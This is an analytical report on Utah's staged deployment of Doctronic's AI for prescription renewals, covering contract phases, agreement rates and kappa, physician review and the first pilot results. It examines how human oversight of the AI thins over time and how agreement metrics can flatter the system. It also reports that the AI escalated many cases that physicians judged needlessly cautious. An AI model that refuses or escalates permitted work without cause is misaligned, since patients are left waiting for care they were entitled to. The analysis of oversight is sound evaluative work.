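# Staged deployment of clinical AI, with agreement thresholds and audits after release

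## What staged deployment is and how Utah came to use it

Staged deployment means releasing a system in phases, each with less human checking than the one before. In medicine, the system makes a decision that a clinician would otherwise make, and clinicians check its work less closely as its record grows. Utah applies the method to AI that renews prescriptions, in pilots that began in January 2026.

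### One renewal, checked three ways

Suppose a woman in Utah has taken lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, for several years, and her prescription has run out. She opens the web application of Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions under a contract with the state. All parties signed the contract in October 2025, and it is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It sets out the steps she follows. She proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network, for a more recent prescription. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any lab tests she was due to have, and applies clinical guidelines to her answers. It then either renews the prescription or hands the case to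 a physician.

An escalation is the transfer of a case from the AI to a human clinician. The AI would escalate the woman's renewal if she had a newer prescription at a different dose, gave conflicting answers, or had symptoms that suggest the drug is harming her. She can also ask for a physician at any point, and her pharmacist can refer the renewal to one.

If the AI decides to renew, the next step depends on the phase. Under pre-issuance review, a clinician checks each AI decision before it takes effect. A physician reads the woman's answers and the proposed renewal, and the pharmacy receives nothing until the physician agrees. If the AI has overlooked a new medicine that interacts badly with lisinopril and the physician objects, she faces little more than a delay.

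Under retrospective review, the AI's order goes straight to the pharmacy, and a physician reviews every case afterward. The system is already in autonomous operation at this stage, meaning that its decisions take effect without a clinician approving each one. For patients, this is the largest change in the whole sequence. A patient may have taken the first tablets by the time a physician objects, and someone then has to reach the patient and stop the drug.

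The sampling audit comes last. It is a recurring review of a fraction of decisions after full review has ended. If physicians read one case in ten, any given patient's case has a 90% chance of going unread. An incident-driven audit, a review started by a complaint, an injury, a security finding or another warning sign, can run alongside it. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* used the term for the final stage of a later Utah pilot. Sampling can find errors that nobody had noticed if they are common enough to appear in the sample. Incident-driven audits can find very rare errors, but only after someone has noticed harm or a risk of harm.

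The term "autonomous" needs one qualification in Utah, because every renewal carries a licensed physician's name. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the physician approves the order either directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the AI. The prescriber of record may therefore never have seen the case.

### What an agreement rate counts

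The agreement rate, which some sources call concordance, is the share of reviewed AI decisions that the reviewing clinician judges correct. A system must reach a set rate, called the agreement threshold, before it enters the next phase. According to the Office, a company that misses a benchmark stops advancing rather than simply getting more time.

The AI makes two kinds of decision, so there is more than one such rate. The table sorts 1,000 imaginary requests. Its row totals follow Doctronic's early results. TechTarget reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of those cases and escalated 28%. The split within each row is invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

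| | Physician approves renewal | Physician does not approve renewal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI renews | 684 | 36 | 720 |
| AI escalates | 168 | 112 | 280 |
| Total | 852 | 148 | 1,000 |

Agreement is 95% on renewals (684 out of 720), 40% on escalations (112 out of 280), and just under 80% overall (796 out of 1,000). A company could truthfully publish any of these as its agreement rate.

The 36 cases at the top right matter most for safety, because in autonomous operation those patients receive a drug that the physician would have withheld. The 168 at the lower left take up physicians' time and make patients wait. Overall agreement counts the two errors equally, so an AI can score higher while becoming less safe. If the same AI stopped escalating and renewed all 1,000 requests, its overall agreement would rise from about 80% to 85%, but the number of renewals that a physician would have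 refused would rise from 36 to 148. Doctronic's contract partly guards against this by requiring the company to report agreement separately for accepted and denied requests.

The escalation row also depends on how agreement is defined. A physician who takes over an escalated case and renews the drug may still think the AI was right to escalate it. If reviewers are asked "would you have renewed?", the 168 cases count as disagreements. If they are asked "was it right to escalate?", some or all of them count as agreements, and overall agreement in the example could reach 96% with no change in the AI's behaviour. The Office tells companies to treat escalation as the tool working correctly, which favours the second question. Anyone reading a published rate needs to know which question the reviewers answered.

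Some agreement also comes about by chance. Two people who approve nearly every request will agree most of the time even if neither of them looks at the patient. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the overall agreement observed, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the AI and the physician decided independently, each renewing their usual share of requests. In the table the AI renews 72% of requests and the physician 85.2%, so pₑ = 0.72 × 0.852 + 0.28 × 0.148 = 0.655. Kappa is then (0.796 − 0.655) / (1 − 0.655), or about 0.41. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The AI that renews everything scores exactly 0 despite its 85% agreement, because it never distinguishes between patients.

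When almost every request deserves renewal, pₑ is close to 1, so a few disagreements can make kappa low even though agreement is high. If the AI and the physician both renew 960 cases, both hold back 8 and split over 32, half in each direction, they agree 96.8% of the time but kappa is only 0.32. Kappa also gives a needless escalation the same weight as a dangerous renewal. It is best read next to the full table, which shows how many requests the AI renewed and the physician held back.

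None of these figures shows that the physician was right. Physicians also disagree with each other, and in its *Regulatory Relief Process* the Office expects companies to publish how often the AI disagrees with human reviewers alongside a measured rate of how often humans disagree with each other. If two physicians differ on 5% of renewals, an AI that differs from one of them on 5% may be no worse than a second opinion, but only if its mistakes are no more serious than theirs, which the disagreement rate doesn't measure.

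### Why release in stages

The alternative to staged deployment is to test a system thoroughly and then launch it, but test results may not carry over to real patients. Doctronic's proposal to the state relied on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Two of the company's founders were among the study's authors. The result is weak evidence that the AI can handle renewing prescriptions, the task Utah was about to permit, because urgent-care patients arrive with a new complaint, while a renewal depends on whether anything has changed since another clinician chose the drug. Even a test on the right task tends to use records that someone has already organized, whereas real patients misremember doses, photograph the wrong bottle and forget to mention supplements.

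Pre-issuance review lets a developer measure the AI on those patients while a physician can still stop the order. The regulator can also refuse to let the AI advance to the next phase, and may be able to return it to an earlier one. The Utah Department of Commerce, in its rubric *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, asks applicants for the benchmarks that govern progress between phases and a protocol for returning to an earlier phase if performance worsens. These safeguards depend on the reviewing physicians noticing the AI's errors. If they approve orders out of habit, agreement will be high regardless of how well the AI performs.

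People often explain the method by comparing it to the training of doctors. A new resident presents a case to a supervisor before acting, later acts first and reports afterwards, and in time works mostly unobserved. In slides on possible long-term models for regulating clinical AI, the State of Utah listed a "digital residency" that the state would monitor. The comparison describes the schedule well, but a supervisor can infer less about software than about a resident. A supervisor hears a resident reason aloud across many kinds of case, and a resident who copes with hard patients will usually cope with easy ones. Software may handle a difficult case and then fail on a simple one for reasons a physician would not anticipate. A software fault also repeats in every patient who fits the pattern, and an update can change the system after its agreement rate has been measured.

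Drug trials are the other common comparison, and the same slides list a "clinical trial framework" among the models. A drug is first given to a small group, mainly to test safety, and then to larger groups as evidence accumulates, with a decision between phases on whether to continue. But the later trials normally compare the health outcomes of patients who take the drug with those of patients who do not. An agreement threshold relies only on a physician's opinion of a decision, with no comparison group or health outcome. Staged deployment also checks an AI most closely in the first stage, whereas a drug faces its most demanding test in the last phase before approval.

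### The legal route in Utah

An AI that authorizes prescription renewals can conflict with state rules on prescribing and telehealth. Utah's way around this dates from 2024, when the Legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office), part of the state's Department of Commerce, and a program called the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory. Most people call the program a sandbox, as the Office acknowledges in *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*. The program's purpose under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) is to study the risks and benefits of AI in use and to recommend changes to the law.

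A company takes part through a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that suspends enforcement of named rules for one company's AI product, for a limited time and under conditions. Both the Office and the head of the agency that regulates the field must sign it. For clinical products, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The applicant has to show that it has the skill and money to run the test, that consumers stand to gain enough to justify the risk, that it can monitor the product, and that the test is suitably small. The contract must set out the limits on use, the safeguards, the relief granted, what users will be told about the product and what the company will report. The Office must audit each participant regularly and may end an agreement at any time, for any reason.

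The statute sets no phases or agreement thresholds. The Office and the company negotiate those and write them into each contract, so staged deployment in Utah is an administrative practice, not a legal requirement. In Doctronic's case, the Office's director can approve changes to the company's plan, including its phases, in writing after consulting the Division. The statute does limit an initial agreement to 12 months. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since May 6, 2026, raised the number of possible 12-month extensions from one to two.

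The state can give up only its own enforcement. It can exempt a product from a rule, cap the penalties, or allow a "cure period" for the company to fix a violation before any penalty applies. For Doctronic, the Division agreed not to act under state rules on unlawful conduct when the AI authorizes renewals, and to relax parts of the telehealth law. Patients keep every legal remedy they had, and laws on privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure stay in force. The National Law Review's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* (2026) described such agreements as "not quite a safe harbor from all liability". The Office lists safe harbors among the benefits it offers companies, but these protect companies from state enforcement, not from lawsuits by injured patients.

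In Schedule A of Doctronic's contract, the Division, which is the licensing authority, agrees not to enforce rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handles, as long as the physician has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. A patient could still sue the physician. The Office's public account is more reassuring than the contract on this point, because it describes the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians as "untouched".

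The Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), reported in July that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. It also reported that Utah had waived the requirements and that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signaled it did not plan to intervene. Utah could waive only the state requirements, so the pilots also depend on the FDA not intervening, which no contract with Utah guarantees.

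The Office signed its first agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, whose app offers teenagers mental health support through their schools. It signed its second in May 2025 with Dentacor, whose dental hygienists may diagnose certain conditions if an AI reading of the X-ray agrees with them. The third was with Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce announced that pilot on January 6 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) and called it the first of its kind that any state had approved. Legion Health followed with a pilot for renewing psychiatric prescriptions. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the Office announced three more clinical pilots on October 5, 2026, including one that allows an AI to prescribe acne medicines the patient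 has never had.

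## Doctronic's agreement: prescription renewals in three phases

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic has a short main text and three schedules. Schedule A lists the rules the state agreed not to enforce, Schedule B reproduces the company's proposal, and Schedule C lists the drugs. The published copy still has "Draft" in its heading, but the parties signed the contract on October 23 and 24, 2025. Its 12-month term began with the last signature, and the state announced the pilot about ten weeks into that term.

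The workflow, the safety protocol and the phases are in Schedule B, which is Doctronic's own description of its system. The contract makes that description binding.

### From request to pharmacy

Before the AI discusses a prescription, Doctronic must tell the patient who runs the service, that the patient is dealing with generative AI, how the company will use and share personal data, and how to complain to the Office. The patient must acknowledge these disclosures before continuing.

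The patient then opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside firm that meets a federal standard for remote identity checks. This check also keeps people from using several accounts to collect extra refills. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), patients in January uploaded an ID and a selfie, chose a pharmacy in the state and paid a $4 service fee.

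The patient next submits a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug, dose and prescriber from the image and compares the patient's name with the verified identity. If this step fails, the request ends, and the patient gets an email address for technical support rather than a referral to a physician. The contract is unclear about whether Doctronic must count such a failure as a denied request.

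If the photograph passes and Surescripts shows no newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the AI takes a medical history in eight parts:

1. the drug's exact name, dose, frequency and route
2. the condition it treats
3. how well it is working
4. new side effects or changes in the patient's response
5. interactions with other medicines and supplements
6. recent changes in health, and whether the patient has had the lab tests that the drug calls for
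7. allergies
8. symptoms related to the drug or the condition

Most of this depends on what the patient remembers and chooses to report. The AI asks whether the patient has had lab tests, but no step in the workflow supplies the results or the patient's chart. This gap matters for a drug such as lisinopril, because doctors use blood tests to watch for changes in potassium and kidney function that patients may not feel. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, examines whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's electronic health record. It compares the advantages of access with the information clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions.

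If the AI then approves the renewal, the order goes through a physician to the pharmacy in phase one, and straight to the pharmacy in later phases. The pharmacist can see that an AI generated the order. Schedule B requires escalation when a case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow, but does not state the thresholds. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a reporter's attempt to refill a normally eligible prescription in Salt Lake City. The system denied the request and transferred the reporter to a video chat with a doctor.

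### What the AI may renew

Schedule C has 192 entries in nine classes. The entries include drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as birth control and blood thinners such as apixaban. The Utah Department of Commerce presented the pilot as a service for people with chronic conditions, but the list also includes drugs for complaints that are usually short-term, such as benzonatate for cough. It contains no controlled substances.

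The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since removed two drugs, according to its FAQ. They are butalbital, a barbiturate in a headache medicine, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones. The FAQ gives no date or reason for the removals. Removing both from the signed list would leave 190 entries, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported 191 in August 2026.

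Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of refills the patient must see a clinician in person or by telehealth. The contract does not give that number, which is to vary by drug according to the accepted standard of care.

Doctronic hopes to widen these limits. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company had left out all injectable drugs for safety but would like to add medicines such as GLP-1s, used for diabetes and weight loss, if the system proves safe. The founders also told Fortune (2026) that they hoped to move on to new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, in low-risk situations, but the present contract allows neither change.

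### The phases as signed

| Phase | Cases covered | Physician review | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it | Share of eligible requests the AI approves; agreement with physicians; successful transmission to pharmacies |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterward | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
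| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month; escalated cases each quarter; performance and clinical outcomes each year | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time from request to pharmacy |

In the first two phases, physicians assess whether the renewal was appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate history, whether it screened properly for drug interactions, and how well it assessed symptoms and reasoned about the case. An agreement rate may capture only whether the renewal was appropriate. For example, the AI might not ask a patient on lisinopril about potassium supplements, which can be dangerous with that drug. If the patient happens not to take any, the physician may agree with the renewal and still object to the history. The case would then count as an agreement, although the same omission could harm a patient who does take them. The contract requires agreement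 rates in the monthly reports but does not require separate scores on the other three points.

The annual review of clinical outcomes could take place only at the very end of the 12-month contract or during an extension. For most of the pilot, the state therefore has to rely on physicians' opinions, reports of harm, and software that screens every conversation.

### A benchmark without a number

Schedule B lists physician agreement as a benchmark in every phase but sets no minimum rate, and the other benchmarks have no numbers either. The text also does not make the move to phase two depend on results. It refers only to the first 250 patients and the next 1,000, so on a literal reading the AI could act alone for patient 251 even if physicians had rejected half of its earlier renewals.

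State officials have described a stricter rule. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), an April 21 letter to the state's medical board, makes "consistent safety" in phase one a condition for phase two. According to the Office's FAQ, Doctronic also needs the Office's approval to advance, and clinical pilots are normally required to meet a numeric agreement rate, but Doctronic's signed contract contains no such rate.

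The Office therefore has to decide how much agreement is enough and which disagreements matter. If physicians agreed with 95% of 250 renewals, they would dispute 12 or 13. Those disputes might all be requests for one more blood-pressure reading, or they might include a dangerous drug combination. According to the April letter, reviewers examine each disagreement and score its risk with an established academic method. This review is more informative than the agreement rate alone, but the contract sets no limit on how many risky cases the state will accept.

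One of the benchmarks, the AI's approval rate, could also conflict with safety, because it rises when the AI renews more prescriptions, including ones it should not renew. The contract sets no target for that rate and no rule for weighing it against physician agreement, so it does not specify how cautious the state wants the AI to be.

Leaving the threshold open is defensible. Utah had no earlier pilot of this kind to draw on, so a number chosen in October 2025 would have been partly a guess. The Office can also respond to the kind of error it sees, which a single percentage would hide. But outsiders cannot check whether Doctronic has earned its move to the next phase, and the Office could accept a lower rate than it first intended without amending the contract.

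### Patients, prescriptions and drug groups

Published accounts differ on when the AI may begin to act alone. The threshold in Schedule B is 250 patients, and Healthesystems reported the same figure in January. That month, Fortune reported 250 renewals per medication category, and Axios, citing Politico, reported 250 prescriptions in each drug class. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, also gives 250 renewals per class.

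These rules differ because a person who renews three drugs counts as one patient but three prescriptions. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return for a second or third prescription.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ explains most of the conflict. The Office changed the rule, so each medication group now advances separately, with the Office's approval, once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The FAQ describes the old rule as 250 prescriptions in total, although the signed contract specifies 250 patients. The FAQ doesn't date the change, but reporters were already describing a rule for each class in the first week of January, so the parties may have agreed on it before the launch. The contract requires changes to be in writing, but searches up to late October 2026 found no written amendment.

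The FAQ does not define the groups. If they are the nine classes in Schedule C, the whole formulary would reach phase two only after physicians had checked 2,250 prescriptions in advance. That would be much stricter than the original rule, but the classes are broad. "Mental Health and Brain Health" includes sertraline for depression, donepezil for Alzheimer's disease and melatonin for insomnia. If the first 250 prescriptions in that class were all for antidepressants, donepezil could advance with them before a physician had checked any donepezil renewals.

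The sources also conflict over phase two. Fierce Healthcare reported in August that the company would check 10% of cases in that phase, but the contract requires physicians to review every renewal decision for 1,000 patients. The Utah Department of Commerce's April letter likewise describes clinicians reviewing prescriptions soon after issue in phase two, with random sampling only in phase three. The FAQ mentions no change to this. Fierce Healthcare most likely attributed the phase-three sample to phase two. Fortune and Dinsmore had also omitted phase two, going straight from 250 renewals to a 10% sample.

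The difference matters because the AI first acts alone in phase two. If each patient has one decision, physicians would read all 1,000 cases under the contract, but a 10% sample would leave about 900 unread. It is also unclear whether the 1,000-patient figure now applies to each medication group or to the whole pilot. The question had not arisen in practice by August 2026, when Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one.

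### Reports, amendments and termination

Doctronic must send the Office a monthly report giving the number of requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and the agreement rate for each group. The report must also cover user complaints and any trends the company's physicians have noticed, and include anonymized excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases. Separately, Doctronic reports its benchmark results and any patient harm it learns of, for which the contract sets no deadline. The contract does not require the company to contact patients after a renewal to find out whether they were harmed.

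About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports, according to its web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The Office had also agreed with Doctronic to collect less data at first, starting with safety and leaving economic and public health outcomes for later. The January announcement had listed adherence and cost among the things the pilot was tracking. The contract permits this kind of change because the company's duties, including reporting, apply "unless the Office determines otherwise in writing".

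The director can amend Schedule B, and the Office can impose additional safeguards. Changes to the agreement itself require a document signed by both sides. It is unclear from the contract which route applies to the drug list, which is both a separate schedule and a condition in Schedule A. Doctronic has promised to share its benchmark results with the state medical board, but the board has no vote on amendments or on moves between phases.

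Either Doctronic or the Office can end the agreement at any time. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the Office can first demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. The agreement becomes void if the Office finds the plan inadequate. There is no specific procedure for sending the AI back to an earlier phase, so the Office would have to use its general powers.

Doctronic had to request any extension at least 30 days before the term ended. On October 24, 2026, a year after the last signature, the Office's FAQ still listed the term as October 2025 to October 2026 and described any continuation as a decision for the Office.

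### The 500-case study

The only measured clinical results in Doctronic's proposal come from its urgent-care study. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 consecutive telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first had a text conversation with Doctronic's AI, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician then received that note, saw the patient by video, and wrote a second note. Afterward, a GPT-4 model from OpenAI compared the two notes.

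The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 405 of 500 cases (81%), and the model judged the treatment plans compatible in 496 (99.2%). A physician then read 97 cases in which the model had found different leading diagnoses, two more than the 95 left over from the 405 matches. The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 and the clinician's in 9, considered the diagnoses the same in 36, and could not decide in 17. The physician could tell which notes were the AI's because they were easy to recognize.

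Hayat and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in June 2025, four months before the state signed the contract. All eight authors own equity in Doctronic.

The 99.2% figure is less impressive than it looks, because plans could differ considerably and still count as compatible. In one published example, the AI assessed a sore throat as probably viral and suggested amoxicillin only if a test confirmed strep. The clinician learned that the patient's daughter had strep, which the AI's note does not mention, and decided to treat for it. The model still rated the plans compatible. The clinician's written plan also refers back to the "plan of care from intake", apparently the AI's own, so the model was partly comparing the AI's plan with itself. On a separate scale of how similarly a clinician would interpret the two notes, the average score was only 6.1 out of 10.

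Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that reading the AI's note first may have drawn clinicians toward its conclusions. They also did not follow patients to learn whether the AI or the clinicians had been right, and write that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". Doctronic's proposal nevertheless cites the study as evidence of the AI's accuracy. An earlier study that Hayat and colleagues cite, of another company's AI at Cedars-Sinai, shows that agreement can be a poor measure of quality. The AI and the physicians agreed in only 56.8% of visits, yet expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal more often than the physicians'.

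The larger problem is that the study included no renewal decisions. The AI never had to refuse a patient a drug they had taken for years and expected to keep taking, so the results cannot show how often it would renew a prescription that a physician would withhold. The study offers some evidence that the AI can take a usable history from patients with other illnesses, since 53% of the patients had at least two chronic conditions.

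The sample was also small for the scale Doctronic had in mind. The authors found no cases of the AI inventing a diagnosis or treatment that the conversation did not support, but with 500 visits they could not rule out a rate as high as 0.7%. The founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the renewal service in its first year. At 0.7%, even 10,000 patients would mean 70 such errors.

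The figure still became part of the public case for the pilot. On the day of the announcement, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. Phase one would produce the first evidence about renewals, but the reviewing physicians would again start with information the AI had gathered and a decision it had made.

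## Doctronic's first results: how often physicians agreed

The Office published the first results from Doctronic's pilot in May 2026. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. This is lower than the 99.2% from Doctronic's urgent-care study, but the two rates measure different things. In the pilot, a physician decided whether a real patient should receive a particular drug, which is much closer to what Utah needs to know.

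### What the Office reported

The results appeared in a data sheet covering five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work. When physicians did not approve a recommended renewal, they asked for more information, such as lab results to confirm that the drug was still suitable. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

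Fierce Healthcare reported the same rates and also described a second review, in which another physician read the cases where the first had asked for more information. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered.

The exact dates of the five-month period are uncertain. The state announced the pilot on January 6, less than five months before the data were published in May. However, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cited Politico as reporting that the program began in December, so the period would have ended around late April or early May.

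Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The fewer the cases, the less precise the agreement rate. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of sampling uncertainty, would run from about 84% to 95% if physicians agreed with 91 of 100 renewals, and from about 89% to 93% if they agreed with 910 of 1,000.

The published rates also combine all the drugs, while the Office now decides on phase two separately for each medication group. Agreement could be much lower in one group even if the combined rate is 91%. If physicians agreed with 70% of renewals in a group that made up a tenth of the total, an average of about 93% across the other groups would still produce a combined 91%. The Office would need the rate for each group, which the press accounts do not give.

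Some of the disagreement may come from the AI's lack of access to lab results, which a better model would not fix. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the state medical board, lists "improved EHR [electronic health record] and continuity of care requirements" among the changes to the pilot but gives no details of them.

### Overall agreement and kappa

The reported rates are enough to fill in a two-by-two table for 1,000 requests, given two assumptions. The first is that a physician who asked for more information counts as disagreeing, because they were not ready to renew the prescription. The second is that a physician who called an escalation overly cautious would have renewed the prescription on the information available.

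| | Physician would renew on the AI's information | Physician would not yet renew | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI renews | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalates | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The 655 is 91% of 720, and the 193 is 69% of 280. Together they make 848 agreements, so overall agreement is about 85%.

For kappa, the agreement expected by chance comes from the totals. The AI renews 72% of requests and the physician would renew 74.2%, so:

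pₑ = 0.72 × 0.742 + 0.28 × 0.258 = 0.606

κ = (0.848 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606) = 0.61

The AI therefore achieved about 61% of the possible improvement over chance. This is meaningful agreement, and it shows that the AI did more than approve nearly everyone. But it is less impressive than "91%" sounds, because the 91% excludes every escalation.

Both assumptions are questionable. A physician who wants a lab result may not think the renewal is wrong, and many of those patients would presumably have turned out to be fine. But in autonomous operation the system would renew the prescription before anyone saw the result, so counting these cases as agreements would hide decisions that the physician would have stopped.

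The second assumption depends on what the reviewers were asked about escalations and which escalations they judged. Fierce Healthcare reports the 69% for "clinical escalations", which may exclude requests that reached a physician for other reasons, such as the patient asking for one. If only half of the 280 escalations were clinical and the rest are excluded, overall agreement would be about 87% and kappa about 0.57.

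The choice of counting rule has a larger effect. The next table applies three rules to the same AI decisions.

| Counting rule | Agreement on renewals | Overall agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first physician's opinion counts | 91% | 85% | 0.61 |
| Approval by either physician counts | 97% | 89% | 0.71 |
| Approval by either physician counts, and every escalation counts as correct | 97% | 98% | 0.95 |

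Each rule can be defended. The last one fits the Office's view of escalation, but it would also give a perfect score to an AI that escalated every patient and renewed no prescriptions.

### Why the second reading could only raise the rate

The increase from 91% to 97% came from a second reading of the disputed cases alone. Suppose the first physician approves a share *a* of the AI's renewals, and the second physician approves a share *r* of those that the first did not. The share approved by at least one of them is:

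a + (1 − a) × r

With *a* at 0.91 and *r* at two-thirds, the combined rate is 0.97. Because *r* cannot be negative, the combined rate cannot fall below the first physician's rate. It would have stayed at 91% if the second physician had rejected every disputed renewal. The first physician's approvals were final, so any mistaken approvals still counted as agreements.

The second physician also withheld approval in about a third of the disputed cases. If the first physicians had asked for more information at random, that share would have been only about 9%, the same as in renewals generally, and the combined rate would have been above 99%. The higher share suggests that many of the disputed cases really were harder or less complete than the average renewal, unless the second physician knew of the first one's objection and was influenced by it. Both physicians had doubts about roughly 3% of the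 AI's renewals. In autonomous operation, the AI would send about 216 such prescriptions to the pharmacy for every 10,000 requests.

Under a fairer method, a second physician would also read a random sample of the renewals the first had approved. The Office could mix these with the disputed cases so that the second physician could not tell which were which.

If the first physician approves 910 of 1,000 recommended renewals and the second approves 60 of the other 90, the agreement rate is 97%. If the sample shows that the second physician would hold back 5% of the 910, or about 45, that physician would approve about 925 of the 1,000, and the rate would fall to about 92.5%. The 5% is invented, but any figure above zero would lower the rate. More importantly, those 45 cases could include a drug interaction that both the AI and the first physician missed, and under the published method no one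 would have a reason to look at them again.

### Do physicians agree with each other any more often?

The Office responds to the disagreements mainly by arguing that physicians also disagree with each other. Fierce Healthcare reports that, according to the data sheet, the second physician disagreed "in most cases" with the first one's request for more information. The State of Utah went further in its slides for the medical board and said that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

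The second readings reported in the press cover only disputed cases, in which the two physicians agreed with each other about a third of the time. To learn how often physicians agree overall, the Office would also need second readings of approved cases.

We can calculate what those readings would have to show. In the same 1,000 renewals, the first physician agrees with the AI 910 times. The two physicians agree with each other on the 30 cases that both held back, plus every case the first approved that the second would also approve. If the second physician would approve all 910, the physicians agree with each other 94% of the time, slightly more than the AI's 91%. The two rates are equal if the second physician would hold back about 3.3% of the approved cases, which is six or seven in a random sample of 200.

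A rate of 3.3% is quite plausible, so the Office's statement may well be true. It may also be based on second readings that the press did not describe.

A system could also pass or fail depending on whether the second reading counts. Doctronic's contract has no agreement threshold, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ gives 95% as the standard in its answers about the newer pilots that diagnose and treat patients. Doctronic's renewals would fail that standard at 91% agreement and pass at 97%. Neither rate would meet the 98% and 99% thresholds in Legion Health's pilot. Any contract that sets a threshold therefore also needs to specify who reads each case and what happens when two readers disagree.

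### Who did the reviewing

Doctronic's own physicians made the judgments behind these figures. The company needs good results to advance, so its physicians have at least an indirect interest in finding that the AI performed well. They asked for more information in 9% of the recommended renewals, so they did not simply approve everything. But they may have missed errors that an outside physician would have found, and the experiments in the next section show how seeing an AI's decision first can affect a reviewer.

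The company's interest could influence the two main rates in opposite directions. A reviewer who wanted the service to grow would be inclined to approve its renewals, which would push the 91% up, and to call its escalations unnecessary, which would push the 69% down. An outside review might therefore find that the AI renews too freely and that more of its escalations were justified.

Fierce Healthcare reported that the Office had started an independent review, and the state's slides list both an "independent 3rd party evaluation" and "third-party validation of reported data". The validation might only check that Doctronic counted its cases correctly. That would be worthwhile, but the company's physicians would still be judging what was correct. A stronger review would have outside physicians decide a random set of cases without seeing the AI's decision or the first physician's opinion.

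Even a perfect review of this kind could not support the claim that Doctronic's AI was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", which co-founder Adam Oskowitz made to Politico in January, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Supporting it would require comparing the outcomes of the AI's patients with those of patients whose physicians renewed their prescriptions.

### Too much caution

The AI's more common error, as judged by physicians, was to escalate a patient whose prescription they would have renewed. It did this in about 87 of every 1,000 requests, while in 65 it recommended a renewal and the physician wanted more information. According to TechTarget, the Office wrote in the data sheet that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The Office expected less caution to improve access in the long term, provided safety did not suffer, but added that "we aren't rushing to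 see that happen."

Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overly cautious decisions. This would save patients a wait and physicians some work. But the AI cannot identify the 87 needless escalations in advance, so a more permissive setting would probably also renew some of the 193 prescriptions that physicians agreed it should hold back. If it renewed all 87 and also 20 of the 193, overall agreement would rise from 85% to about 92%, but so would the number of renewals that a physician would have stopped, from 65 to 85.

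The reviewers would also need to measure agreement again after any substantial change in how readily the AI renews.

### Severity, incidents and benefits

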